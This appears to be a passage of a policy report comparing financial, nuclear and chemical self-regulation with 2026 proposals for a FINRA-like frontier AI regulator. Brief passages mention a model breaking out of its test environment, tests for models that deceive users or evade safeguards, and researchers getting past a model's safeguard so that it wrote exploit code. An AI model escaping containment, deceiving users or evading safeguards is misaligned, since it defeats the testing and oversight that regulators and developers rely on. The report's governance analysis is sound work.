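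Supervision is also difficult because many of the suppliers have their headquarters and much of their equipment outside the EU. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) noted in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that some of the designated companies are EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. Under a non-binding memorandum, the ESAs can inspect premises in Britain only if the supplier consents and the UK authorities do not object. They normally have to give three to six weeks' notice. A supplier with nothing urgent to hide will probably agree, but the need for consent makes these inspections a poor way to investigate an uncooperative one.

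### The UK's critical third parties

The British system has a similar purpose but divides the work differently. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that the financial sector's growing reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). Parliament created the regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury, a government department, decides which suppliers are critical third parties. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then jointly oversee those suppliers and can make and enforce rules for them.

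The Treasury designated the first four suppliers with effect from 13 July 2026: Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK. On 17 November it added BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock, an asset manager, was designated for Aladdin, the investment software it sells to other firms. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

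Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that in January 2026 a parliamentary committee called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury Committee has also suggested that the government may need to consider specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The designations so far meet only the cloud part of the January request. The Treasury says it expects the total to stay small, though the law sets no maximum.

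A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, which resemble the general principles for licensed financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. More detailed requirements cover areas such as the supply chain, technology and cyber resilience. Conventus Law summarises one of them as requiring the supplier to have a "systematic and effective approach" to changes in a service on which the financial system depends, including changes to the technology behind it.

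A designated company has these duties without holding a licence. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that designation is not authorisation, and that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. The Treasury's July announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, also excludes "firms' wider operations" from oversight.

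### Singapore's handbook for AI in finance

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has brought banks and their suppliers together to write guidance on AI. MAS published 14 principles for the responsible use of AI in finance in 2018. It then worked with financial firms, consultancies and technology companies on the Veritas Initiative, which turned the principles into a method and a set of tools between 2020 and 2023, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*.

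Project MindForge followed, with generative AI as its first subject. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Project MindForge* lists six banks in the first phase (DBS, OCBC, United Overseas Bank, Standard Chartered, Citi Singapore and HSBC), along with Google Cloud, Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture, the local banking association and MAS. They produced a framework for the risks of generative AI and a reference architecture, which lists the components a firm would need to build a generative AI system. The architecture did not tie firms to any one company's platform. The second phase added insurance and asset management.

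That phase ended in March 2026 with an AI risk management toolkit, including handbooks and case studies from DBS and other firms. MAS led 24 industry partners in developing it, according to MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026). The main handbook explains how a firm can find out where it uses AI, judge how serious the risks are and keep an inventory of its systems. It also covers controls from a system's development to its retirement, and the staff and equipment a firm needs for this work, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*.

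The handbook gives financial firms practical, non-binding advice on following a separate document, MAS's Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which were still a proposal when the toolkit appeared. MAS guidelines are not law either, so a firm that departs from them commits no offence, but MAS can count the departure against the firm when it assesses how risky the firm is. The consortium therefore supplies the method, while MAS sets the expectations and supervises the firms. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) reports that the handbook's contributors plan to update it to reflect those expectations, and that MAS has said it will set up a workgroup on AI risk management.

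This arrangement is close to what the Reserve Bank of India's AI committee recommended, with industry writing the tools and the licensed firm responsible for the result. One advantage is that people who build AI systems help write the advice on controlling them. But Google Cloud and Microsoft helped write the framework by which banks may later judge their products, and a supplier has little reason to propose a test that its own service would fail. MAS limits this conflict of interest by keeping control of the guidelines.

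Neither document gives MAS authority over a technology company that takes part in MindForge. A bank that follows the handbook can control how it chooses, tests and monitors a model it buys. It can ask the developer about the model's training, but if it dislikes the answer, it can only buy a different model.

### A developer that sells to banks

A hypothetical developer rents out a model that 200 European banks use to check payments for fraud, and it earns 5 per cent of its revenue from them. The banks have come to depend on the service, so the ESAs designate the developer as a critical supplier, and the British Treasury does the same.

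Supervisors can now ask about the security of the developer's servers, its plans for an outage, and what happens when it replaces the model with a new version. If the new version misses frauds that the old one caught, the banks have a problem even though the service never went offline. The British requirement on managing changes seems to cover this case, because the model is part of the technology behind the service.

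Overseers could even ask about some of a fraud model's training. An attacker who tampered with the training data might teach the model to approve payments to certain accounts. That would be a security flaw in the banks' service, so an overseer could reasonably ask how the developer checks its data. But the overseer would be concerned with the fraud model's reliability, not with whether the developer should train a more powerful model.

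Next, the developer trains a far more capable general model and plans to release it to the public. No bank uses it yet. The supervisors have no power to demand tests for dangerous capabilities, delay the release or stop the developer from using the model internally. If criminals later use the model to attack banks, supervisors can tell the banks to improve their defences, but they can't make the developer withdraw it.

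Bank supervisors gain some influence if banks adopt the developer's new model for checking payments, but by then the developer may already have sold it to everyone else. Even if the supervisors ordered every bank to stop using the model, the developer would lose only 5 per cent of its revenue, and it could accept that loss and carry on. The same threat would matter more to a company like Bloomberg, which earns much of its income from financial firms.

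Supervision could still have some benefits outside finance. The developer has to protect the systems that store its models' weights for the banks' sake, and if the same systems serve other customers, those customers are better protected too. This is probably the most useful side effect, since a thief who stole the weights could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. But the developer could avoid most of the cost by giving the banks a separate, better-guarded service and leaving its other services unchanged.

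An ambitious overseer might argue for a wider role if the developer tests experimental models on the same network as the banks' service. A model that broke out of its test environment could damage other systems and cause the banks' service to fail, so the overseer could claim a legitimate interest in how the developer contains its experiments. This argument is plausible until the developer puts the experiments and the banks' service on separate networks, after which the overseer has no reason connected with the banks to ask about the experiments.

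The cloud companies on the European and British lists also rent computers to AI developers for training. Neither regime requires them to check what those customers train, because renting computers to a customer outside finance is not a service to a financial firm. Separate proposals would require cloud companies to make such checks for AI safety reasons.

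## Nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers: self-regulation with and without sanctions

American nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers have tried to police the main hazards of their own plants through bodies they set up after disasters that damaged the reputations of both careful and careless firms. These bodies have a wider scope than bank supervisors, who can question a technology company only about the services it sells to financial firms. The nuclear body works alongside a public agency that can close a plant. The chemical programme, as first run, had no outside inspectors and expelled nobody for breaking its rules.

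### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Thomas points out that direct regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent the accident. Later that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an SRO that no government agency supervises.

Every company responsible for building or running a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since INPO was founded, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). In 2007, dues from its 27 members, based on how many sites and reactors each had, covered most of its $81.6 million budget. All 14 directors were chief executives or presidents of member utilities. Unlike FINRA, INPO has no public governors on its board, only an advisory council of people mainly from outside the industry.

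INPO regularly sends a team to each plant to watch the staff at work and compare what it sees with INPO's performance objectives, which often exceed legal requirements. The teams include engineers from other utilities, who know what a well-run control room looks like. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments such as these visits. The team presents its findings to the company's senior managers, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5.

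INPO and its members keep the reports confidential, but chief executives find out which plants do best. INPO told the Senate that it had recognised 31 plants in the top category at one of its annual conferences for chief executives. The executives there could infer which of their colleagues' plants had been rated lower.

A poor evaluation can also affect a company's insurance. Members of the industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), have authorised INPO to share their evaluations with NEIL, which checks them for anything that might make a plant uninsurable. If a company ignores INPO's warnings, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company, though it had never suspended a member by 2007. Suspension would make insurance harder to get and so threaten the plant's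 operation.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, licenses and inspects the plants. INPO does not normally send the NRC individual evaluations, but encourages plants to let NRC staff read them on site. If INPO discovers a defect that the law requires a utility to report, INPO must make sure the NRC hears of it.

INPO reports large improvements. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent, most plants had no such shutdowns, and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen by a factor of seven. These figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO rather than the NRC or better equipment. The improvements also partly paid for themselves, since a plant that rarely shuts down sells more electricity.

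The main independent study is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the damage that one operator's accident would do to all the others. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But he later described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", whose power to punish backed INPO's advice.

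### Peach Bottom

INPO's pressure failed for more than two years at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter to a committee of the company's board, and the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that the plant's performance was declining and told the two most senior executives about weak supervision and low standards. A year later INPO gave the plant its lowest rating, 5. The managers reacted so defensively that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986 INPO sent a small team to check on progress, and Pate met the two executives privately to discuss a recent mistake with the control rods, which regulate the reactor. That October INPO raised the rating to 4.

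The NRC had done no better. Gallo's *Enforcement History* records that the agency had taken repeated enforcement action against the plant since 1981. In June 1986 it imposed a $200,000 penalty for errors by licensed operators, which it blamed partly on complacency. In November its chairman met the chief executive to express concern.

Late in 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. They reported what they saw to management, without success, and then to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Staff later told the company's investigators that operators had slept on duty, played video games and fought with rubber bands. On one reported occasion, everyone in the control room was asleep. It took engineers working beside the operators every shift to expose this, less than six months after INPO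 had raised the plant's rating.

The shutdown did not immediately change the company's management. Its recovery plan placed most of the blame on the operators. In August, Pate told the board's committee that the plan might satisfy the NRC but that any improvement was unlikely to last. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the executives. His spokesman called it "the strongest tongue-lashing" he had ever heard Zech give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO inspected the plant again that month and returned it to category 5. When INPO's team presented its results in October, the company's chief executive asked, in effect, whether the team realised that the company had just reorganised.

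Pate's letter of 11 January 1988 was much harder to ignore. He called the operators' behaviour an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and objected that the company had punished operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at headquarters. He asked the chief executive to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January. He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group.

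The NRC's order and INPO's letter probably worked together. The order kept the plant closed until the company could satisfy the NRC. In the letter, INPO told the board that its executives were the cause. Other utilities ran INPO, so the board could hardly dismiss its view as that of people who did not understand nuclear power. Neither private criticism nor a $200,000 fine had achieved this. Insurance seems to have contributed little before the shutdown. NEIL had made access to INPO's evaluations a condition of cover, and the company had agreed in November 1984, but Pate's chronology mentions no action by the insurer.

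### Responsible Care as first run

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had about 180 members by 2000, launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, nearly five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the association required every member to adopt the programme.

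Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures and staff but did not limit their emissions. For example, members had to keep reducing their waste, but each chose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled anyone for this reason when King and Lenox published their study in 2000. It had begun offering help to members that were progressing slowly. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this restraint, because it often limits the penalties that competitors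 can agree to impose on one another.

### Comparing members with other firms

American factories above a certain size must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used these reports to compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their sample contained 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

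King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a simple total in pounds would treat a mild solvent like a poison. They based the weights on the size of spill that requires emergency action, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and calculated:

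relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions

Suppose two plants make the same product with 200 employees each, and each is expected to emit 100 units. If one emits 130 and the other 80, the first is dirty for its type and the second is clean. King and Lenox put these differences between actual and expected emissions on a common scale and averaged them across each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight.

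In 1990, members polluted more than other firms after this adjustment, and they also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. Over the next six years, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but they still found no benefit from membership. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect.

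The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members reduced theirs faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that non-members may have sped up because the programme drew critics' attention to them. If so, Responsible Care had a benefit that comparing members with non-members would not show. King and Lenox also caution that their models explain little of the variation in improvement, and that members may have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their emissions more carefully.

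### Why a weak performer joins

A heavy polluter has more to fear from lawsuits, protesters and inspectors than a clean firm does, so it gains more from a respectable label. King and Lenox compare the label to insurance. After an accident, for example, a member can argue that it followed accepted practice. The label offers this protection as long as outsiders cannot easily tell good members from bad ones.

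Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the least desirable firms. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem alongside free riding and moral hazard, which here means that a firm makes less effort after joining. An example with invented numbers shows how enforcement affects the decision to join.

| | Clean firm | Dirty firm |
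|---|---|---|
| Value of the label | 2 | 5 |
| Membership dues | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of meeting the code | 0 | 6 |
| Gain from joining if nobody checks | 1 | 4 |
| Gain from joining if the body enforces the code | 1 | −2 |

If nobody checks whether members follow the code, a clean firm and a dirty one both join, and the dirty one gains more from joining. The dirty firm stays out if the body enforces its code, so enforcement can improve the membership even if no member changes its behaviour.

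King and Lenox found no sign that dirty members had made the label worthless and driven the clean firms away, though this could happen in theory. The firms that joined or left after 1990 were much like the existing members. Some large companies also have a good reason to join a weak programme, because a company the size of DuPont suffers so much from the industry's bad name that it may gain from improving it, even if smaller firms contribute nothing.

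### Selection or an effect of membership?

The gap in emissions in 1990 mostly reflects which firms joined, because the programme had just begun. The slower improvement afterwards is harder to interpret. Membership may have relieved the pressure on firms to clean up. But firms with old equipment may also have joined because they expected to struggle to cut their emissions, in which case they would have improved slowly anyway.

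Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate these explanations. They looked for factors that made a firm more likely to join Responsible Care but should not have directly affected emissions at the plant they were studying. For instance, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too, although nothing had changed in Louisiana. Another factor was whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

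They published their final results in 2013, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of cuts.

The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the firm's other plants. This is a strong assumption for a company like Dow, which can move engineers and designs between sites, though Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested it statistically. The estimate also changed between versions of the study. In an earlier draft, based on fewer plants, pollution relative to plant size rose by 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some of the calculations. Together, the two studies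 provide good evidence that early Responsible Care did not reduce members' pollution, but much weaker evidence that the programme increased it.

### After outside certification

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, reformed the programme in the early 2000s. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the council replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member had to obtain third-party certification. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

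Later studies do not show that certification made plants cleaner or safer. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. To account for industry-wide trends, they compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants, and found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

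Certification may have had some effect that these results don't show. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement is hard to detect, and some members may have prepared for certification before it became compulsory. But a certificate for a management system does not guarantee low emissions. An auditor can confirm that a company sets targets and reviews them every year, even if the targets are easy. An AI developer could pass a similar audit by showing that it had a procedure for testing its models, without showing that the tests would find a dangerous model.

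### Few firms, shared losses and a licence

INPO's methods are easier to use in a small industry. With 27 members, it can visit every plant and gather all the chief executives in one room. The American chemical industry had about 1,500 firms, most of them outside the association.

Utilities also had less reason to keep secrets from one another, because regulation limited competition between them. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* warned that cooperation between oil companies would raise more serious antitrust concerns than cooperation between regulated utilities, and that companies would worry about exposing proprietary information. Frontier AI developers are few, like the nuclear operators, but cooperation between them raises antitrust and confidentiality concerns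 similar to those of oil companies. INPO says, however, that its members continued to share safety information after some of them began to compete.

Nuclear operators also insure one another through NEIL, so careful operators can lose money as well as public trust after an accident at a badly run plant. Chemical firms mainly shared a reputation. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect that reputation by changing what people think of the industry instead of how much it pollutes.

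INPO's dependence on a licensing authority is its hardest feature to reproduce. William Reilly, co-chairman of the oil spill commission, said any INPO-style body for oil companies would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The Frontier Model Forum has neither strong sanctions nor a licensing authority behind it.

An AI consortium could still copy the parts of INPO that do not depend on licensing, such as visits by engineers from other companies, rapid exchange of incident reports and direct warnings to a member's board. However, visits and warnings alone did not fix the problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

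## The plans for a federally supervised AI self-regulator

INPO's advice influenced nuclear operators partly because a public agency could close their plants. In 2026 a law student, Google, the head of Google's AI laboratory and the US Treasury Secretary each supported a plan for an AI self-regulator that would also be backed by a federal agency. All four plans drew on FINRA. By early December, Congress had enacted none of them.

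### From an article to a White House proposal

Mark Thomas published his plan in April, while he was a student at Harvard Law School. He wanted Congress to create a supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organization, which would be the Frontier Model Forum with new legal powers. He thought the plan could pass because industry wanted a federal law to override state AI rules and needed safety advocates' support to get it, while the advocates could not get enforceable rules if industry blocked every bill.

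The Trump administration was considering a much milder measure, an executive order on voluntary government reviews of new models. In May the president postponed it because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared for America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had spoken to him in the hours before he postponed it. Officials had already rewritten the draft to forbid mandatory licensing, but Sacks still worried that voluntary reviews might become mandatory, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*.

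The order Trump signed on 2 June kept the reviews voluntary. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026)).

### The Fable 5 restrictions

Within weeks, without using the new order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed the models under export controls a few days after their launch in June. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards, according to TechCentral. Anthropic said the researchers had simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them.

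Anthropic answered that less capable models from its rivals could do the same. But the controls barred foreign nationals from using the two models, and the company disabled both worldwide overnight. It then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without established rules or procedures, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. It released the model to the public in July after tests and talks with the Commerce Department.

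These events gave developers a commercial reason to want a regulator, since a company that can lose its best product overnight may prefer a published test, even a strict one. Officials also had reasons to change course, and privately admitted that a wholly hands-off approach was untenable, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for federal AI policy in June. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) links to Thomas's article and proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, which industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own version. He had spent months briefing the administration, rival developers and European officials, and he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. Satya Nadella of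 Microsoft praised the plan, and Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions".

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's reprint, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal and Trump had not yet seen it. The proposal would let Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, set safety standards jointly with the AI companies. The June order had already put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for AI cyber threats and given Wiles a role in designating frontier models, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

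None of these bodies would probably have spared Anthropic the weeks it lost. Under Hassabis's plan, the body would have tested Fable 5 against a published protocol before launch and worked with Anthropic on flaws that appeared later. But as TechCentral notes, the government would keep its export-control powers and could still act outside the protocol. Only a statute could restrict those powers, and none of the four plans proposes one that would.

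### The order that stalled

During the summer, officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for companies with state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The order had reportedly stalled by 28 August, as Hess (2026) confirms in *US still pinning down AI approach*.

The cause is uncertain. The disagreement that delayed the May order continued. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a model in July that rivalled the best American ones, Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval of models. Yet *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks also saw merit in Hassabis's idea and preferred it to direct government regulation, so his opposition cannot be the whole explanation.

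Departments were also competing to lead on AI policy. In July the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, resigned after about three months. Kahn writes that the office had reportedly lost influence in these disputes. An order naming the SEC as supervisor would have settled part of that contest, which may have been enough reason for someone to delay it.

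Thomas argues that an executive order could not have created the whole system, because compulsory membership and binding rules need a statute. Until Congress passes one, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry in the national interest, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that is exempt from antitrust liability. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that follow the resulting standards.

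Congress has not passed the statute. Senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body, would write the safety standards. Government and independent experts would test models, and auditors would verify compliance before release. Republican senator Dave McCormick has instead supported a body like FINRA. Meanwhile, the companies have turned to a body of their own.

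### Four designs

Thomas revised his plan in July, and the table shows the later version. Bessent's plan is known only from press reports, so several of its entries are blank.

| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis | Bessent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations | The same figure at first, then a capability test | Developers whose models pass set benchmark scores | – |
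| Supervisor | An agency built around CAISI | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, for example | Federal government | SEC |
| Board | Independent majority of two or three | Independent and industry directors | Independent majority with technical experts | – |
| Funding | Levy on computing providers | Industry | Mostly industry | Undecided |
| Checks | Staff audit developers and test models | Yearly audits of procedures, later of models | Tests of models up to 30 days before release | Undecided |
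| Consequence of failure | Blocked release, suspension, fines or a bar | – | No US release, once review is compulsory | – |
| Start | Voluntary until a statute passes | Procedural audits before model audits | Voluntary until the tests prove reliable | Close to the voluntary June order |

Anyone with the training records can apply the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But it measures the scale of training instead of what a model can do, so a developer could stop just below it and still have a dangerous model. Thomas would let the supervisor designate companies that plainly organise themselves to avoid the rules. He and Google both want to replace the threshold with a test of capability. Google's test would measure how much a model could help with a cyberattack or with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

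Whoever sets the threshold also decides who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules. Thomas has the supervisor set it because existing members would choose a threshold that suited them. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, leaves the choice to the new body and expects the "frontier" label to be prestigious enough that developers will want it. Weak chemical companies also had good reason to want the Responsible Care label, so the prestige of the "frontier" label would depend on how hard the tests were to pass.

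The first audits Google proposes would reveal the least about a model. Once a year, an outside firm would use a predefined set of documents to check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could correct problems before the report became final, and the FARO would receive the report in confidence. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass as easily as a chemical company with modest targets. Google envisages audits of the models themselves only after the FARO has adopted technical standards.

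Under Hassabis's plan, the self-regulator would test models from the start, with help from federal agencies and the national laboratories. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs that a model deceives its users or evades its safeguards. Staff would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write some in secret, so that developers could not train a model to pass them without making it safer. Kahn describes the review as starting at least 30 days before release, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", which is a maximum. Unless the protocol also set a minimum, a developer could hand over its model two days before launch.

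Thomas's plan covers more of a developer's internal work than the other three. Models used only by the developer's own staff would also have to pass the safety tests, whereas Google and Hassabis concentrate on models that are about to go on sale. Each developer would name safety officers, who might need a licence from the SRO to sign off on an evaluation. This licence would give the SRO a power over individuals similar to FINRA's power to bar brokers, even though the officers' employer needs no licence to train models.

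His SRO would also have a reason to keep writing rules, because the supervisor could ask for a rule on a given subject by a fixed date and write its own if the SRO's answer was inadequate. Such a deadline is the obvious remedy for delays like that of Japan's crypto association, which was slow to write its anti-money-laundering rules.

Thomas assumes salaries of about $1 million for experienced AI engineers. A hundred of them would cost $100 million a year, or about 6 per cent of FINRA's operating revenue. In April he expected AI companies to pay through fees. By July he preferred a levy on companies that supply computing power. These companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no single developer could threaten the body's budget.

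### A model that fails a biological-risk test

In Thomas's hypothetical example of how his SRO would work, a developer's new model scores above a set threshold on the SRO's benchmark for biological risk. The model is not banned, but before deploying it, even internally, the developer must run a specified set of further tests and submit the results.

If the results are inadequate, the SRO blocks the release unless the developer adds safeguards. For example, the developer might train the model to refuse certain questions about viruses and then test it again. If the developer disputes the finding, the two sides first try to agree on a settlement that would fix the problem. If they can't, the dispute goes to a formal hearing. The developer can appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

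If the developer released the model without finishing the process, the SRO in Thomas's April version could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. In extreme cases, it could bar the company from operating. If the SRO did nothing, the supervisor could ask a court to suspend the model. His July version leaves suspensions after release and large fines mainly to the supervisor, while the SRO handles examinations and lighter measures such as extra tests or closer monitoring.

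Thomas sets no deadline for the appeals. John Saad's case against FINRA took fourteen years, and a frontier model can lose most of its commercial value within a year, so a developer that won its appeal late would gain little. The Cato Institute suggests that Congress set time limits for agency review in advance and decide whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards while it appeals.

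The hearing could be inconclusive. Anthropic's tests for biological knowledge had stopped giving clear results by early 2026, and *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. A developer could argue that a high score shows textbook knowledge but little practical danger. The panel would have to judge evidence that experts disagree about, so the rule would need to specify which side loses when the evidence is unclear.

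### A dozen members instead of three thousand

Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, each with far more political influence than a typical brokerage firm. Kahn lists several complaints that even FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than full compliance. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, found that FINRA did not apply its new "restricted" label for high-risk firms to any firm in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it.

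Thomas replies that a small membership is also easier to watch. Bernard Madoff could hide among thousands of firms, but the public and the supervisor would closely watch a dozen AI developers. Each developer would also want the SRO to examine its rivals, since each rule burdens some companies more than others. This last argument seems weaker when all the members dislike the same rule. Nasdaq's dealers, for example, were also rivals, yet nearly all of them avoided odd-eighth quotes.

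Thomas's main defence is the board. In April he proposed giving every member firm a seat, but he now wants members to elect a smaller number of industry governors, who would be outnumbered by independent ones. Each new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. On a board of nine independents and seven industry governors, that means at least five independent votes and four industry votes. Industry could not appoint a sympathetic governor by itself, but four of its governors could block any critic. Thomas hopes for governors with the temperament of an activist investor, and this procedure could easily exclude them.

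FINRA's board shows why the statute should require a public majority. Thomas cited FINRA's public majority as a precedent in July, and by November FINRA had asked the SEC for permission to reverse it.

The Council on Foreign Relations article compares an industry-funded AI body to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The article, two of whose three writers were senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and NIST, proposes using only non-industry money to define "safe." AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but someone would have to find the non-industry money every year. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbying firm's AI chief, proposes another safeguard in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), under which any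 compulsory regime would expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it.

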